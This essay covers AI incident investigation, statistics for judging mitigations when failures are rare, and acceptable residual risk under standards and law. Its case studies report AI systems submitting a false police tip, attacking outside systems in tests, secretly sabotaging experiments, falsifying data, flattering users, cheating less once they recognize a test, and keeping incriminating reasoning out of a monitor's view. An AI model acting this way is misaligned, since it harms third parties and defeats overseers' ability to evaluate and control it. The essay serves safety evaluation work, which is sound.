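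Several defenses can fail for the same reason, though the picture makes it easy to imagine the holes lining up by chance. Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that explanations built from chains of events miss why defenses fail together. One of her examples is the 1984 gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The plant's refrigeration unit, gas scrubber and flare tower were all out of operation at the time, which would have been extremely unlikely if the failures were independent. But the plant was losing money, and cuts to staff and maintenance had weakened all its defenses.

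Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, so an investigator following her approach asks who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information they had, and why their decisions seemed reasonable to them. Suppose the team that trains the assistant and the team that runs the filter are both under pressure to reduce complaints about refusals. Each loosens its own safeguard slightly and relies on the other to catch the harmful outputs its own misses. An investigator looking for a broken part would find none, because each part works as its designers intended.

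Reason's concept of latent conditions already covers many decisions of this kind, so Leveson's criticism applies less to his whole theory than to investigations that only list the holes in the safeguards.

Anthropic described a similar problem in August 2026. By that spring, the company was producing training tasks faster than it could check them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious tasks for a person to review, but reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. More careful reviewers might have caught some of the flawed tasks, but there would still have been more tasks than the system could handle.

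### Choosing a root cause

Suppose the filter missed the newspaper's answer because its threshold was too loose. A manager had loosened it because customers complained that the filter blocked too much harmless work. An investigator could trace the causes further back, to the filter's training data and the budget for collecting it. The safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach something familiar or something they know how to correct. The "root cause" they name often reflects what they want to fix.

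Focusing on the threshold makes sense if the aim is to prevent a recurrence, because the developer might be able to change it in an afternoon, while retraining the model would take months. This focus becomes misleading when the developer presents the threshold as the only failure.

According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the internet connection open in its July incidents. Anthropic later blamed the models' conduct too. Closing the connection protects outsiders during the next test, but the models remain as likely to misbehave wherever they have internet access.

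The most important safeguard may be one that was never in place. Anthropic later wrote that it had relied largely on how the test environment was set up. It should also have stated limits in the models' instructions, checked that the environment was sealed, and monitored the tests as they ran. A list of failed safeguards would have included only the environment's setup and omitted the three that were missing.

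### Faults in the software around the model

Companies attribute failures in their products to very different causes. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to the software that runs the model. The faults did not involve harmful outputs, but similar ones could undo a mitigation without changing the model's parameters.

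One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, then 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to how the servers shared their load. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got many bad answers and others got none. Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, such as Thai characters in an answer to an English question. If a fault like that caused a harmful answer, a developer who replayed the request on a working server would measure a tiny risk for that query and wrongly conclude that the harmful answer was bad luck.

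The other fault began when engineers misidentified a root cause. Anthropic's sampler had sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature 0, and engineers added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they attributed the problem to a mismatch in numerical precision, fixed that and removed the workaround. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper bug in the step that finds the most likely tokens. That bug could drop the top token too, and it appeared or disappeared depending on factors such as whether debugging tools were on. In the earlier two-token example, where the refusal has a probability of 0.999, dropping the top token would leave only the harmful one.

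Anthropic's postmortem gives unusually concrete evidence, including dates, the share of requests that the routing fault affected, and short pieces of code that reproduced the sampling problems. However, engineers never reproduced the deeper bug on Sonnet 4, and they linked it to Opus 3 because users' complaints were consistent with it. Privacy controls also limited their access to the conversations that had gone wrong, so the postmortem explains why answers got worse overall but not why any particular user got a bad one.

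A developer can also rerun a safeguard to see whether a better version would have worked. After a later fault in its coding tool, Claude Code, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that caused it. According to InfoQ (2026), the reviewer found a caching bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and could see enough of the surrounding code, but not when it used Opus 4.6.

### Tests that shared a blind spot

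In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic, or too eager to please. ChatGPT flattered users, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If so, no single change was the root cause, and leaving out any one of several might have prevented the problem.

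The update then did well in OpenAI's automated tests, though none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial also liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results from users.

The trial was a weak safeguard against this fault. OpenAI's trials rely on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to training. A model that has learned to please users will do well on a test of whether they are pleased. The expert testers relied less on that feedback, so their doubts deserved more weight than their small number might suggest.

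OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It gives no figures for how common sycophantic answers were before and after the update, and no results from training the model without each change, so we can't tell how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. OpenAI also reports that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it found no evidence of a broad effect.

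### Instructions and the model that follows them

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote hateful posts on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update that had accidentally added outdated instructions, which were live for 16 hours (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*). The company tried removing parts of the instructions to find the lines responsible. Willison (2025) quotes the three lines it identified, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to go along with hate speech already in a thread.

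Removing lines from the instructions and resampling is a good way to find out what raised the risk, but xAI's explanation doesn't give the rate of such posts with and without each line. It also leaves open why a few sentences about tone were enough to make this model write them. That depends on the model's training, and The Decoder points out that xAI has disclosed little about Grok's training data or alignment methods. xAI blamed the instructions and published the new ones, so outsiders can inspect those but not the model that followed them.

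Musk had first given a different explanation, that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". Both explanations could be true, since the posts may have required hostile users, the outdated instructions and a model that complied with both.

### Safeguards that may weaken together

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which followed reports of people using ChatGPT during acute mental health crises, describes weaknesses in two safeguards. The model's safety training can become less reliable as a conversation grows, so ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later. The content filter also sometimes underestimates how serious content is and fails to block it.

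OpenAI gives no rates or experimental results for either weakness, and it doesn't explain why long conversations weaken the training. It also doesn't say whether the filter tends to fail in the same conversations as the model. Both might miss a person's distress if it emerges gradually and no single message looks alarming.

OpenAI has since reported improvements. According to The Decoder, the company said a later model was over 95% reliable in longer, more difficult conversations, which still allows failures in up to one in 20 of them. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI announced further changes to help ChatGPT notice risk that builds up over time.

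### A false tip that went to spam

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description", although the page contained no description. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists such form submissions among several kinds of misbehavior, all from the company's own tests and internal work.

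The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) adds that Anthropic didn't discover the tip until September 28 and that officials didn't explain why it went to spam. The model had left the name and contact fields empty. If that was why the website marked the tip as spam, a tip with an invented name might have reached a detective.

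Anthropic attributes most of the actions in its report to "persistence", which Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes as working around a restriction when a task can't be completed as given. That doesn't fit the tip well, because no restriction blocked the form. Anthropic thinks the model seems to have been producing example content in the tip, without trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though it says this view may change. The gap in the instructions and the wording of the tip are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show how often the model would do this again.

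Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic's new blocking tools stopped every case in the report when the company tested them. This is weak evidence that the tools would stop new cases, because tools built in response to known failures may miss other kinds. Anthropic also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring works. While access is off, a model in one of those evaluations can't send the police another false tip, regardless of why Haiku 4.5 wrote the first one.

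## How can developers tell whether a mitigation worked when failures are few?

A single failure after a mitigation can be strong evidence that the mitigation worked, as long as nothing else changed. Suppose the developer retrains the assistant at the end of March to make harmful answers rarer, and exactly one user receives a harmful answer in April. The assistant handles 10 million requests a month, and without the retraining, about ten of April's answers would be expected to be harmful. The probability of seeing exactly one is about 1 in 2,200 if the retraining had no effect, compared with 37% if it cut the risk by 90%.

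A clean record is weaker evidence when it covers fewer requests. Suppose the developer checks after the first three days of April, when the assistant has handled 1 million requests, and finds no harmful answers. The chance of this is 37% if the fix did nothing and 90% if it cut the risk by 90%. A developer who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should now be only 71% sure that the fix worked.

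### What zero failures rule out

Surgeons face the same problem with complications that none of their patients has had yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended a formula from the statistician Hanley, known as the rule of three. If none of n patients had the complication, and n is more than 30, then

95% upper bound on the risk = 3 ÷ n

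The rule follows from the chance of seeing no harmful outputs in n independent trials, which is about exp(−np) when each trial has a small risk p. That chance is 5% when np is 3.0, so a risk above 3/n would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. For a harm so serious that the risk must stay below 1 in 3 billion, developers need about 9 billion such trials, or 25 years of traffic for a model that receives a million queries a day.

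A few failures raise the bound without making it useless.

| Failures seen | 95% upper bound | Bound after 3 million trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 ÷ n | 1.0 in a million |
| 1 | 4.7 ÷ n | 1.6 in a million |
| 2 | 6.3 ÷ n | 2.1 in a million |
| 4 | 9.2 ÷ n | 3.1 in a million |
| 10 | 17.0 ÷ n | 5.7 in a million |

When developers publish a result of zero failures, it often rules out less than it seems to. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran each of 12 models 20 times in a simulated research job where the model had objected to an experiment. Ten of the models never secretly sabotaged the experiment, but for each of them, zero failures in 20 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

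The trials must also be independent. A developer could reach 3 million trials by sampling 100 answers to each of 30,000 requests. If the remaining risk comes from a few requests that nearly always fail, the 100 answers to one request count as little more than one trial. The test then shows only that such requests make up less than about 1 in 10,000 of the traffic.

Some statisticians object to how people use the rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for combining the result with prior information, as in the three-day example, and warns that using the upper bound to be cautious can backfire in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several 95% bounds gives a bound more pessimistic than 95%, and that comparisons between interventions can become incoherent. Suppose one fix has no failures in 1,000 tests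 and another has two in 2,000. A developer who compares the first fix's bound (3 in 1,000) with the second's observed rate (1 in 1,000) will prefer the second. But the second fix's own bound is also about 3 in 1,000, so the tests give no reason to prefer it.

### Comparing two months

Now suppose the assistant gave 12 harmful answers in March and four in April, with equal traffic. If the risk didn't change, each of the 16 failures was equally likely to fall in either month, like 16 tosses of a fair coin. The probability that four or fewer fall in April is

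(1 + 16 + 120 + 560 + 1,820) ÷ 65,536 = 0.038

The numbers in parentheses are the number of ways that zero, one, two, three or four of the failures could have happened in April, and 16 coin tosses can turn out in 65,536 ways. A fall at least this large would happen by luck about 4% of the time. If April had less traffic than March, the same method works with a weighted coin.

This is fairly good evidence that the risk fell, but the size of the fall is very uncertain. The best estimate is a cut of two-thirds, and the 95% range runs from a cut of 92% to a rise of 10%. Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. If a fix halves the risk and the count drops from ten to five, a drop at least that large would happen by chance 15% of the time even if the fix had no effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a halving, the developer would need about four months of traffic from before the fix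 and another four from after it.

Counting failures earlier in the system can show sooner whether a mitigation worked. The assistant's model writes about 100 harmful answers a month, and the filter stops 90 of them. If retraining had no effect, the chance of the model's count falling from 100 one month to 50 the next would be about 1 in 30,000. The developer would still have to retest the filter on the retrained model's harmful answers.

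The coin-toss calculation also assumes that failures are independent. If one user caused eight of March's 12 failures by repeating a request, the comparison is closer to five separate sources in March against four in April, which is almost no evidence that the mitigation worked.

### Falls that the fix didn't cause

Developers often make a fix because a month was unusually bad, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Suppose the assistant's true average is eight harmful answers a month. Each month has an 11% chance of 12 or more, but a year has a 76% chance of including at least one such month. If the developer responds to such a month with a useless fix, the expected count for the next month is still eight, and there is a 10% chance of four or fewer. A fall from 12 to four is therefore more than twice as likely as the coin-toss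 calculation suggests. Comparing April with the average of earlier months, excluding the one that prompted the fix, removes most of this bias.

The same thing happens with individual requests. Suppose the developer collects requests that have failed once, retrains the model, sends them again and finds that 60% now get harmless answers. In the earlier example where 20 risky requests caused most of the harm, a failing request had only about a 40% chance of failing again, so the old model would also have given harmless answers to about 60% of the collection. To measure the effect of retraining, the developer has to send the requests to the old model again as well.

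A change in users can also look like a successful fix. If the customer whose software sends badly worded requests leaves in April, harmful answers will fall even if the fix did nothing. Rates also vary a good deal without any such obvious change. In the OpenAI study of simulated deployments, Carroll and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior in about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations. For the typical kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed between that model and the next. Part of this variation may come from OpenAI's own updates to the models' instructions. Still, a developer who compared two months at random could easily mistake ordinary variation for the effect of a new model.

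The count includes only the harmful outputs that someone found. If the assistant gives 20 harmful answers in both months, but news coverage leads users to report 12 of them in March and only four in April, reports will fall by the same amount as before. A better search can also raise the count. Anthropic's first scan for cybersecurity incidents found three but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. The fourth incident had happened in January 2026, so its discovery in August did not mean that the models had become worse.

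Finally, a fix may work only on the wording that someone reported. After the newspaper's story, many people will probably try the published request. If the developer trains the model to refuse that odd phrase, their attempts will fail and the complaints will stop, even though other wordings may be as risky as before.

### Randomized rollouts and held-out variants

A developer can avoid most of these problems with a randomized rollout, which gives the fix to a randomly chosen half of users and keeps the old version for the rest. Both groups use the assistant in the same month, read the same news and are monitored by the same detection system, so a bad March or a departing customer can't explain a difference between them. If the old version gives 12 harmful answers and the new one gives 4, the 4% calculation applies without the earlier concerns about timing.

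The developer should assign each user to one version rather than assigning each request separately. Otherwise, someone whose request is refused by the new version may reword it and reach the old one, which would make the versions harder to compare. This design also leaves half of users without a fix that probably helps, which is hard to justify when the harm is severe. Releasing the fix to groups of users in random order still allows some comparison and eventually gives everyone the fix.

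Another option is to send the same recorded requests to both versions without showing anyone the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports such a comparison on 54,218 coding tasks from the company's employees, with a program simulating the responses of the model's tools. An automated monitor flagged severe misbehavior, such as deleting stored data without asking, 34 times for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two models were equally risky and the flags independent, a gap that large would occur less than 1 time in 5,000. The 95% range for the reduction is roughly 30 to 70%. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity level, but by the rule of three, the rate of such flags on tasks like these could still be as high as 1 in 18,000.

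Developers can test whether a fix extends to new wordings, which replays don't show, by holding out some versions of the request that failed. They write many versions, give a random half to the team making the fix and keep the rest for testing. If the failure rate falls from 10% to 0.1% on the versions the team saw, but only to 6% on the others, the fix has mostly taught the model to recognize particular sentences.

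Versions of a prompt from the same source tend to resemble each other, so a stricter test keeps everything from one source out of training. In one set of tests for Astra, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacking program that it had not used to produce training data. It also built some tests after training had finished. In one of these, the model should respect a barrier such as an access error. Sol looked for a way around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. A held-out set loses its value once the team starts adjusting the model in response to the results.

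### When false alarms outnumber failures

All these comparisons depend on a judge to decide which answers are harmful. Suppose the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 0.1% of harmless ones. In a month with ten harmful answers among 10 million, it would flag about 10,000 harmless answers and nine harmful ones. A fix that removed nine of the ten harmful answers would lower the expected number of flags from 10,009 to 10,001, but chance alone typically moves the monthly number of harmless answers flagged by about 100.

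If the developer knows the judge's error rates, there is a standard correction. Let r be the true rate of harm, s the share of harmful answers that the judge flags and f the share of harmless answers that it flags. Then

share flagged = r × s + (1 − r) × f

and solving for r gives

r = (share flagged − f) ÷ (s − f)

This correction works well when harm is fairly common. If the same judge flags 2% of answers to a set of difficult requests, the corrected rate is (0.02 − 0.001) ÷ (0.9 − 0.001), or about 2.1%.

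Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't work for the assistant's ordinary traffic, because the developer never knows exactly how often the judge flags harmless answers (f). Suppose people check 100,000 harmless answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged 100. The true value of f could easily be between 0.08% and 0.12%, which means between 8,000 and 12,000 false alarms a month. Subtracting 10,000 from the number of flags could therefore give an estimate of 2,000 harmful answers, or of minus 2,000, when the actual number is ten.

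It is better to have people, or a more accurate judge, read everything the first judge flagged. That would leave about nine confirmed cases, and dividing by s, here 0.9, gives ten. But s is hard to measure when real examples are scarce, and reading unflagged answers doesn't help much. If people read 30,000 of them and find nothing harmful, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three, or about 1,000 a month.

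Reviewers can also reject correct flags. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes testing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks that offer a chance to cheat. The model's account of its work was so convincing that the judge's flags at first looked like errors. A closer reading showed that the model had claimed to use numbers that differed from the ones in its code.

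If a judge flags few responses, few can be false alarms. In the study by Carroll and colleagues, some kinds of misbehavior had rates of a few per 100,000 responses. A judge that wrongly flagged 0.1% of responses would have reported at least 100 per 100,000, so the judges' false-alarm rates for those kinds must have been far lower. The low rates don't show how much misbehavior the judges missed.

A mitigation can change the judge's error rates. OpenAI's monitor relies on the reasoning Astra writes before acting, and the company found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor caught 80% of Sol's severe misbehavior but only 40% of Astra's. Sol's 73 flags would then represent about 91 real cases and Astra's 34 would represent about 85, so nearly all of the apparent improvement would disappear.

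### What developers have measured in use

In October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the effect in three ways. The table shows how much less often the new model's responses fell short of the company's standards. The last column is calculated from the pass rates OpenAI published for its automated tests, such as a rise from 27% to 92% for severe symptoms.

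| Subject | Real traffic, compared with August's GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings of hard cases, compared with GPT-4o | Automated tests on hard cases, compared with the previous GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 responses) | 89% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 responses) | 61% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | about 80% | 42% (507 responses) | 94% |

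The improvement is probably real, since all nine figures show one and the clinicians' ratings don't depend on an automated judge. Its size is much less certain. OpenAI gives no ranges for the figures from real traffic and doesn't state how often responses fell short before or after the change. It also introduced other safeguards around the same time, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, and describes no randomized comparison that would separate their effects. The clinicians agreed with each other on only 71 to 77% of ratings, so even a judge that matched one clinician perfectly would often disagree with another.

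OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. It warns that at such low rates, small differences in measurement can change these estimates a lot, and even an accurate detector may flag more safe conversations than unsafe ones.

OpenAI's next major update, in May 2026, came with less informative figures. The company reported that safe responses in long, difficult conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others, but it gave no baseline rates and no rates from real traffic. If the 50% is a relative change, safe responses could have risen from 60% to 90%, which would remove three-quarters of the unsafe ones, or from 40% to 60%, which would remove only a third.

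Difficult test conversations help find weaknesses, but they may not predict well what happens in use. Carroll and colleagues looked at 13 cases in which the real rate of some kind of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's tests on challenging prompts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in seven of the 13, about as often as chance would. Replaying ordinary conversations with the new model correctly predicted the direction in 12.

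The replays predicted the rates themselves less accurately. Overall, they did no better than assuming that the rates would stay the same, partly because many barely changed. In the worst case, they forecast that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web, but the real figure was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering might fix. A replay of 1 million conversations would usually miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million, so Carroll and colleagues suggest adding a form of importance sampling.

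System cards for new models mostly report tests of this difficult kind. Astra's includes one fairly clean measurement of a single mitigation, a set of instructions about when an agent must ask for approval. OpenAI ran simulated office tasks with and without the instructions, which cut the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Without the number of runs, we can't tell whether the smaller change is due to chance.

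Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports small changes in both directions. In longer conversations, for example, the model did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations. Anthropic says a slight drop on elections is within the margin of error. With so many categories, some differences will look significant by chance. If a developer checks 20 unchanged categories at the 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed.

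### Models that recognize a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognizes it and behaves differently. Carroll and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It classified 99 to 100% of transcripts from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. Most of the tests had obvious giveaways, such as exam-style questions. This shows that the model can tell tests from real use when asked, but it doesn't show that the model behaves differently in tests.

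In a forum post, peralice measured how two Claude models' behavior changed when a line was added stating that their task was part of a benchmark. The task offered an easy way to cheat.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

With the line, the newer model seems to cheat 87% less than the older one, compared with 40% less without it. The experiment covered one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. But it gives a rough estimate of the effect that cheema wanted Anthropic to report, and it shows how a developer could overstate an improvement by testing both models under conditions that only the newer one responds to.

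Some developers have discounted their own results for this reason. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on its tests of blackmail and other extreme acts. It explained that the model often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so its behavior in them might not match what it would do in a real case (quoted in Willison, 2025). Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Chance can't explain a gap that large. Yet Apollo considers Astra's low rates weak evidence about its alignment, because at the highest reasoning setting the model mentioned being tested in about half of samples.

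Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model behave better. In the research job that Lynch and colleagues simulated, Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of the 12 runs where it suspected a test and in four of the eight where it didn't mention one.

That study also shows why passing an old test is limited evidence. Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail scenarios, so Lynch and colleagues looked for new situations in which models misbehave. In the research job, no Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment, but Opus 4.6 interfered without permission in 13 of 20 runs and told the team. The progress on blackmail may be real but not extend to cases where an agent openly overrides its users. The comparison between models is rough, because the researchers developed the scenario by testing it on a few of them, and a model with a low rate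 may fail in a different version.

The sharpest contrast is between Sol and Astra. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test that gave models extremely hard cybersecurity problems and planted a forbidden target they could attack to get the answer more easily. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI had not trained Astra on similar planted targets, though it had penalized cheating and unauthorized actions in general.

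UK AISI then tested Astra in simulations where the forbidden route involved attacking outside software projects on the internet, and found that it did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to Astra's system card, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The training may have taught Astra to avoid the kind of target that OpenAI planted, but not to stay within the limits of a task. Or Astra may have attacked because it recognized that it was in a simulation, as it may have in UK AISI's scenarios based on the July incident. A developer who had seen only the first test would have concluded that the problem was gone. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI updated the card to stress that seeing no failures in its tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

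## How much residual risk is acceptable, and who answers for it?

Any developer who releases a model accepts some residual risk, mostly on behalf of other people. Makers of machines and medical devices have long had to do the same, and their safety standards set out how to decide when the residual risk is low enough.

### What safety standards mean by acceptable

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines risk terms for people who write international safety standards. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after measures to reduce risk are in place. Tolerable risk, which the guide treats as synonymous with acceptable risk, is the level people accept in a given context, based on society's current values. A product is safe when its risk is tolerable. The guide advises against using "safe" as a label because the public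 takes it to mean protection from every hazard. It recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet", for example.

By these definitions, ten harmful answers a month don't in themselves make the assistant unsafe. But the guide gives no numerical limit, only considerations such as what is achievable, what the product is for and what further improvement would cost. Standard-setters should review the tolerable level when new technology makes a lower risk affordable, so a rate that was acceptable in March might not be in June if a better filter has come out.

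The guide says designers should first make the product itself safer, then add guards, and only then rely on information for users, because guards can fail and people may ignore instructions. The assistant's filter is a guard, and a notice telling users to check its answers is information. Fine-tuning is harder to place because it changes the product, but the model can still produce the dangerous material. Leaving that material out of the training data would be closer to what the guide calls inherently safe design.

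ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, requires each manufacturer to set its own criteria for acceptable risk, judge every residual risk against them, and then judge the overall residual risk. If a risk is still too high and reducing it further isn't practicable, the manufacturer can try to show that the medical benefits outweigh it. An AI developer following this approach would decide before testing how many harmful answers of each kind to tolerate. That would make it harder to set the limit afterward to match whatever rate the tests found.

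Electropedia's *residual risk* (2013), an entry in an online dictionary of engineering terms, separates the risk that the designer leaves from the risk that remains after the user's own measures. The difference matters when a developer sells the assistant to businesses. A business's customers face a lower risk than the developer measured if the business adds its own filter, and a higher risk if it turns the developer's filter off.

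### Severity and scale

The assistant's ten harmful answers a month could be ten rude remarks or ten answers that each lead to a death. The probability is one in a million either way, but few people would find the two equally acceptable.

The rate of harmful outputs is also only part of the probability of harm, which under Guide 51 includes people's chances of avoiding or limiting the harm once something dangerous has happened. If 1 in 50 people who receive dangerous instructions from the assistant follow them and are badly hurt, ten such answers a month lead to about 2.4 serious injuries a year. A developer who reports only the ten answers leaves out the number of injuries, which matters most to a regulator.

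If use of the assistant doubles to 20 million requests a month, the expected number of harmful answers doubles to 20, even though each request is as safe as before. To keep the number at 10, the developer would have to cut the risk per request to 1 in 2 million. Whether it must do so depends on whether the limit applies to each person's risk or to the total harm.

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates industrial hazards, has used limits of the first kind. It treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should normally have to bear. Between the two, companies must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If the assistant had 2 million users and caused ten deaths a month, the average user's yearly risk would be about 1 in 17,000, which is within the upper limit. If both the users and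 the deaths doubled, that risk would stay the same, so a limit on individual risk could permit 240 deaths a year if enough people used the assistant.

### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 9* is the official text of the AI Act's rules on managing risk in high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Providers must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. The residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk must both be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also test their systems against "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance.

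The article doesn't specify who judges whether residual risk is acceptable, and it sets no thresholds. An earlier draft required "any" residual risk to be acceptable. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* called that requirement unworkable and argued for adding reasonableness and a comparison of costs and benefits. The final article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, but it still doesn't mention costs. The Act accounts for severity partly by sorting uses into categories. According to *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, more severe risks trigger stricter controls.

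None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Even then, they mostly won't apply to an ordinary chat assistant.

The same law introduced a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2, 2026. A developer can break it unintentionally if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An output with a probability of one in a million is foreseeable when the system receives 10 million requests a month. It is less clearly reproducible, since someone who repeated the request would almost certainly not get it again. The article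 gives no rate at which an output becomes reproducible.

For the most advanced general-purpose models, the Act's duties have applied since August 2025. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code's chapter on risk, available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, each company must define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. It must then add a safety margin for uncertainties, such as the chance that people get around its safeguards, and release the model only if the risk is still acceptable. The criteria normally depend on the model's capabilities, and companies can choose whether to consider how often it does harm. But a serious incident, or even a near miss, can oblige the company to reconsider its justification, so one rare output can reopen the decision to release the model if it is serious enough.

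### Is an expected failure anyone's fault?

A developer that forecasts ten failures a month can't plausibly call each one an unforeseeable accident. It doesn't know which users will receive harmful answers, but it is almost certain that some will, and it released the assistant anyway. Developers can reply that anything used by enough people will predictably harm some of them. A vaccine maker also expects a few serious reactions, and we don't normally blame it for them if it has taken every reasonable precaution.

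The law of negligence mostly supports the developer's reply. A claimant has to show that the harm was foreseeable and that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. The forecast helps to establish the first but not the second. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test for the second, under which leaving out a precaution is careless if

cost of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

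The assistant's developer rejected a stricter filter that would have cut harmful answers from ten a month to one. Suppose the filter would also have blocked $200,000 worth of harmless work a month. If each harmful answer causes an average loss of $50,000, the filter would have prevented losses of $450,000 a month, and rejecting it was careless. If the average loss is $1,000, it would have prevented only $9,000, and the developer was right to reject it.

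Growth can raise the standard of care, so that a service can't reasonably omit a precaution that was too expensive when it was small. Doubling the traffic doesn't change the case for the stricter filter, which would prevent twice as much harm but also block twice as much harmless work. Retraining, though, costs about the same however many people use the model. If it costs $2 million and prevents five losses of $50,000 a month, it pays for itself in eight months, or in four if traffic doubles.

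Strict liability makes the developer pay for harm caused by a defective product, however careful the developer was, so the dispute moves to what counts as a defect. In much of American law, a bottle that leaves the factory with a crack is defective even if the maker's quality control was excellent. If the design of every bottle is at fault, the claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer. If each of a model's answers counts as a separate product, like a bottle, the developer pays for every harmful answer. If the product is the model itself, every user received the same one, and the claimant has to show that a better design was available, which brings back most of the argument about reasonable care.

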